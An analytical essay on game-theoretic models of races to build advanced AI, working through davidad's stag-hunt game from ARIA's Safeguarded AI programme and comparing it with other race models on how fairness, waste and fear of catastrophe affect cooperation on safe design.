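The model, in an appendix to the thesis, is a game between two players, such as rival companies or countries. Each chooses once between safe design and mainstream development. Safe design means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the period of acute risk is over. Winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident is worth 1. An accident leaves both players with 0, whoever caused it. The other assumptions are:

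- The probability of an accident is 0.6% if the winner used safe design and 50% if the winner used mainstream development.
- If both players make the same choice, each wins half the time. A safe player beats a mainstream player only 5% of the time.
- The loser to a mainstream winner gets 10% of the winner's payoff. The loser to a safe winner gets 99%, because davidad assumes that safe design will be multilateral.
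- Safe design keeps about 66% of the value of mainstream AI.

The last figure is a discounted total. If the restriction lasts T years, and safe systems deliver a fraction α₀ of unconstrained AI's value during that time, the fraction of total value they keep is

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

where γ = 1/1.0533 discounts each year by the US interest rate at the time. With T = 10 and α₀ = 16.9%, α is about 0.663. Only about 7 of the 66 percentage points come from the restricted decade itself.

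| Own choice | Other's choice | Calculation | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.994 × (0.663 + 0.657) / 2 | 0.66 |
| Safe | Mainstream | 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | Safe | 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657 | 0.51 |
| Mainstream | Mainstream | 0.5 × (1 + 0.1) / 2 | 0.28 |

If the other player chooses safe design, a player gets 0.66 by doing the same and 0.51 by racing. Mutual safety is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing only its own choice. But if the other player races, safe design yields 0.08 and racing yields 0.28, so a mutual race is also an equilibrium, although it leaves both players much worse off. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. With these payoffs, a player does better with safe design only if it is at least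 57% sure that the other will choose it too.

### How much waste and inequality mutual safety can survive

davidad summarises the conditions for cooperation as a safe period of less than 15 years, with more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value along the way. According to a revised version of the thesis, people currently expect 30 years and 3%. Mutual safety would then be worth only about 0.23 to each player, less than the 0.28 from a mutual race, so they would not even want an agreement. davidad hoped that a successful programme would change these expectations to 13 years and 6%. That would make mutual safety an equilibrium, but only just, with a payoff of 0.53 against 0.50 for racing.

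The thesis does not examine what happens if safe design divides its benefits less equally. The thresholds below come from recalculating its game with some inputs changed, and do not appear in the thesis.

If the loser of a safe race gets less than about 49% of the winner's payoff, mutual safety stops being an equilibrium. At 10%, the same share as in a mainstream race, each player gets 0.36 from mutual safety and would get 0.48 by leaving it. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players prefer mutual safety to a mutual race but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Proofs that each player's risk stays within its limit do not guarantee the loser any share, so the assumed 99% share has to be secured in some other way.

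Waste has a similar effect. With the loser's share at 99%, safe design must keep about 51% of total value. Safe systems must deliver about 9% of unconstrained AI's value during the safe period if it lasts 15 years, and about 4% if it lasts 14.

Fairness can partly make up for waste, and the reverse:

| Loser's share of the winner's payoff | Total value that safe design must keep | Value needed during a 10-year safe period | Value needed during a 15-year safe period |
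|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 51% | 0% | 9% |
| 75% | 57% | 0% | 21% |
| 50% | 66% | 16% | 37% |
| 10% | 88% | 70% | 77% |

The zeros mean that the safe system could produce nothing for ten years, as an idle controller would, without driving the players away. It would still keep 59% of total value, because the players expect the full benefits afterwards. With near-equal sharing, waste during the safe period can drive players away from mutual safety in this game only if the period lasts longer than about 13 years.

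That result requires patient players. If they discounted the future by 10% a year instead of 5.33%, safe systems would have to deliver about 20% of unconstrained value during a ten-year period. At 15% a year, they would have to deliver about 34%. Companies whose investors want quick returns may be that impatient, and players who doubt the benefits will ever arrive have less reason to wait ten years for them.

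The assumed danger of mainstream AI matters even more. davidad chose the 50% accident probability because it is the least confident figure, not as an estimate. As a rule of thumb, the share of the value that safe design keeps has to be slightly higher than the probability that mainstream AI avoids an accident. If the players put the chance of an accident at 20%, safe design has to keep about 81% of the value, and at 10%, about 91%. At 1%, even the full value would not quite be enough. Waste is therefore most likely to drive parties away when they consider the unsafe alternative almost safe, as a factory might with an ordinary power controller.

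The game also assumes that neither player knows in advance who will lose, whereas parties who negotiate a division do know. Suppose they can divide the joint payoff from mutual safety, about 1.31, in any proportion. A party that leaves has a 95% chance of winning a race that ends well half the time, so it stays only if its share is at least 0.5, or about 38% of the total. A 60–40 split would keep both parties in, but an 80–20 split would drive away the party with the smaller share.

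Improvements above these thresholds still help, because they reduce how much the players have to trust each other. If safe design kept 80% of the value, a player would need to be only 40% sure that the other player would choose it, instead of 57%. If the loser's share fell from 99% to 75%, the player would need to be 72% sure. But raising the loser's share from 99% to full equality lowers the required confidence by only about half a percentage point.

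The game therefore supports guaranteeing each party a credible minimum, which value floors could express. Every split between 38/62 and 62/38 keeps both parties in the system, so the game does not single out one exact division.

### Why a certified optimum can still lose to an unsafe rival

An efficiency certificate covers only permitted policies, but a party thinking of leaving also considers alternatives that break the limits. Aggressive, for example, would give the factory 9 instead of the 6 from Shared. The factory might decide that the extra benefit justifies the extra risk, and a valid certificate for Shared would give it no reason to stay.

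The same can happen in ARIA's game. Suppose the best permitted design keeps only 40% of the value of mainstream AI. A developer could prove that no safe design does better, but both players would still have an incentive to race. A value floor, based on what a party could get by leaving, addresses this problem more directly. If no safe design meets the floor, proving this would show that the parties need another measure, such as subsidies for safe systems or penalties for unsafe ones.

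A certificate of efficiency helps more if the developer has been lazy. If the developer offers a design that keeps 45% of the value when a safe one that keeps 60% exists, an efficiency requirement would force it to find the better design. A floor of 51% would do the same without requiring a proof about every alternative. However, the floor has to be set according to a party's best outside option, which may be private or may change as mainstream AI improves. An efficiency requirement does not depend on a correct estimate of that option.

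### Race models and the cost of losing

ARIA's conclusions could depend on its particular payoffs, so it helps to compare models with different structures. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a level of caution from 0 to 1. Capability varies randomly across teams, between 0 and a maximum μ, and the team with the highest capability minus caution wins. The probability that the winner avoids a disaster equals its level of caution. If it does, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

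If a team lowers its caution s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e on average. On the other side, the team has a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and would then face a higher risk of disaster. When teams do not know anyone's capability, these effects balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full caution if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and μ = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 75% if a loser gets nothing and 50% if a loser gets half as much as the winner. If a loser gets three quarters as much, both teams choose full caution. With five teams, the probability of disaster would still be 60% at that share, so a division that keeps two teams careful may be too unequal for five.

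A team's enmity toward its rival may make it mind losing even if it gets an equal share of the benefits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds an agreement to this model under which the winner gives a fixed fraction of its profits to agreed causes. This narrows the gap between winning and losing and can reduce the danger, but the size of the effect depends on how much the losers value those causes. The parties would therefore have to agree on who chooses the causes.

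Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two countries that can race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the winner's advantage W is the fraction of the winner's payoff that the loser misses out on. For equally capable countries, their formulas make a mutual pause stable if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × ½ − 1

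Here C is the loss from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, e is the base of natural logarithms, and σ measures technological uncertainty. With σ = 0.1 and a loser who gets nothing, mutual restraint is stable only if C is at least about 1.6. If the loser gets 30% of the winner's payoff, a C of 0.8 is enough. As in ARIA's game, a mutual race is often stable too. In the first case it stays stable until C reaches about 8.9, so fear of catastrophe can make restraint possible without guaranteeing it.

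In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Tan argues that fear of catastrophe may not deter deployment at all once a race is under way. Suppose either side's AI would cause a catastrophe with probability one half, and each side would then lose D. If the first player's prize is 1 and the second player's share is S, deploying first is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × D, and letting the rival deploy first is worth ½ × S − ½ × D. The advantage of deploying first is therefore ½ × (1 − S), which shrinks as the second player's share grows but does not depend on D. Tan shows that either enough sharing or enough private liability for unsafe deployment can remove the incentive to deploy when the expected result is negative.

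Fear affects players differently in the two models because restraint has different consequences. In ARIA's game, a player who chooses safe design makes an accident less likely, whereas in Tan's, a player who holds back only lets the rival cause the same catastrophe. In both models, however, a larger share for the loser weakens the incentive to race.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the size of this effect for three AI companies competing for a commercial prize. Gan adopts a scenario in which racing takes them through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. In the baseline, the prize makes up half of what the companies stand to gain. Gan's equations imply that cutting that fraction to a quarter would lower the probability to about 49%. If speed did not affect who won the prize, the probability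 would fall to 12%. A binding common rule on research speed would lower it to 6%.

These percentages illustrate a scenario and do not predict real risks, but they suggest that the size of the prize can matter a great deal and that safer technology alone may not stop a race. In Gan's model, companies respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels about a quarter to a third of the safety gain.

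None of these models includes a proof that a division is optimal. The players' behaviour depends on the gap between winning and losing, and the parties can narrow that gap without finding the best possible policy.

### Measuring, promising and proving benefits

A critic can accept that benefits affect safety and still see no need to prove anything about them. If the factory receives too little power, its managers will see this on the meter long before anyone produces a certificate, and a developer who wants to keep the factory as a customer can improve the service. davidad's original plan likewise relied on comparisons with existing controllers.

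Safety proofs may even attract users. The 2024 thesis looked for applications where people hesitate to use AI because it is unreliable. Customers there may not accept any mainstream alternative to a guaranteed controller. If so, the controller could waste some benefit without driving anyone away.

Measurement is less useful when the parties must commit before the benefits arrive. In ARIA's game, a player gives up the chance to win a mainstream race in return for up to 99% of the winner's payoff, most of it after the restricted decade. If the other player then keeps everything, the loser will measure the shortfall too late to act on it. A proof that the agreed policy meets a value floor for each player would give them some assurance in advance, provided they trust the world model. The proof would fail if hidden terms favoured one side and left the other below its floor.

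But a proof about a policy does not stop the winner from replacing that policy. To rely on a promised share, the loser needs some control over the system or a way to punish a breach. The joint ownership Critch proposes could provide this and might avoid the race altogether. A treaty could instead require payments afterward, so the AI policy itself would not have to be fair. If the hospital gained much from Hospital-first, for example, it could pay the factory. The parties would then have to enforce the payments, because an efficiency certificate for the policy cannot.

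Restraint may also be possible without a formal division of benefits. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time and observe each other's progress. When the most advanced capabilities get too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. If that risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting restraint by firms tied at the safety threshold is not. If the risk is high, restraint is an equilibrium and unrestricted racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, because it can build a lead before its rival responds.

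This suggests spending effort on verifying what rivals are doing before trying to prove that a bargain is optimal. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information about capabilities can increase the danger. The teams in their model choose their level of caution only once, so they can use the information to judge when cutting corners might benefit them, but cannot respond to each other later. For rivals who can watch each other and adjust, the newer model is probably the better guide.

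Nobody has observed real parties choosing between a certified safe system and an unsafe one under such conditions, so all these payoffs are assumptions. The models all predict an effect in the same direction, but none can establish whether the minimum share in a real negotiation would be 20% or 60%.

### What ARIA's change of strategy does to the argument

The programme that produced the game no longer expects the agreement that the game was meant to support. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad said each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than expected. davidad now expected that many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop through its own machine-learning research would appear anyway. According to ARIA's programme page, this progress had also falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous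 dual-use AI openly available.

In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann considers it less likely that countries will agree in time on gatekeepers, which are systems that let an AI act only within agreed and verified limits. The programme now aims instead to make society more resilient, and ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure.

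In the game, a player without such a consensus has to assume that the other will choose mainstream development. Safe design is then worth 0.08 and racing 0.28. Even if safe design kept the full value of mainstream AI, its payoff would rise only to about 0.10, because a safe player wins only one race in 20. Equal sharing among safe players doesn't help either, because there is no other safe player to share with. The game therefore gives little support to efficiency certificates in the situation that Ammann now considers more likely.

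Making capable models openly available also increases the number of possible racers. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when nobody knows anyone's capability, adding teams makes disaster more likely, and each team must be less averse to losing before it will be careful. A bargain between two governments may not bind the many companies and groups that can download a capable model.

For many ordinary systems, a simpler form of the argument still holds. A hospital that buys a verified firewall is better protected whether or not its neighbours buy one. It will compare the new firewall with its current one on price, speed and protection, and may reject a safe product that slows its network too much. Developers therefore have good reason to measure performance and perhaps to guarantee a minimum, but the hospital is unlikely to ask whether the firewall is Pareto-optimal.

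The prospects for cooperation may also change again. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development of AI capabilities, and that the leaders of several rival companies soon supported the idea. The same month, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. So a company that slows down still has little assurance that its rivals will slow down too.
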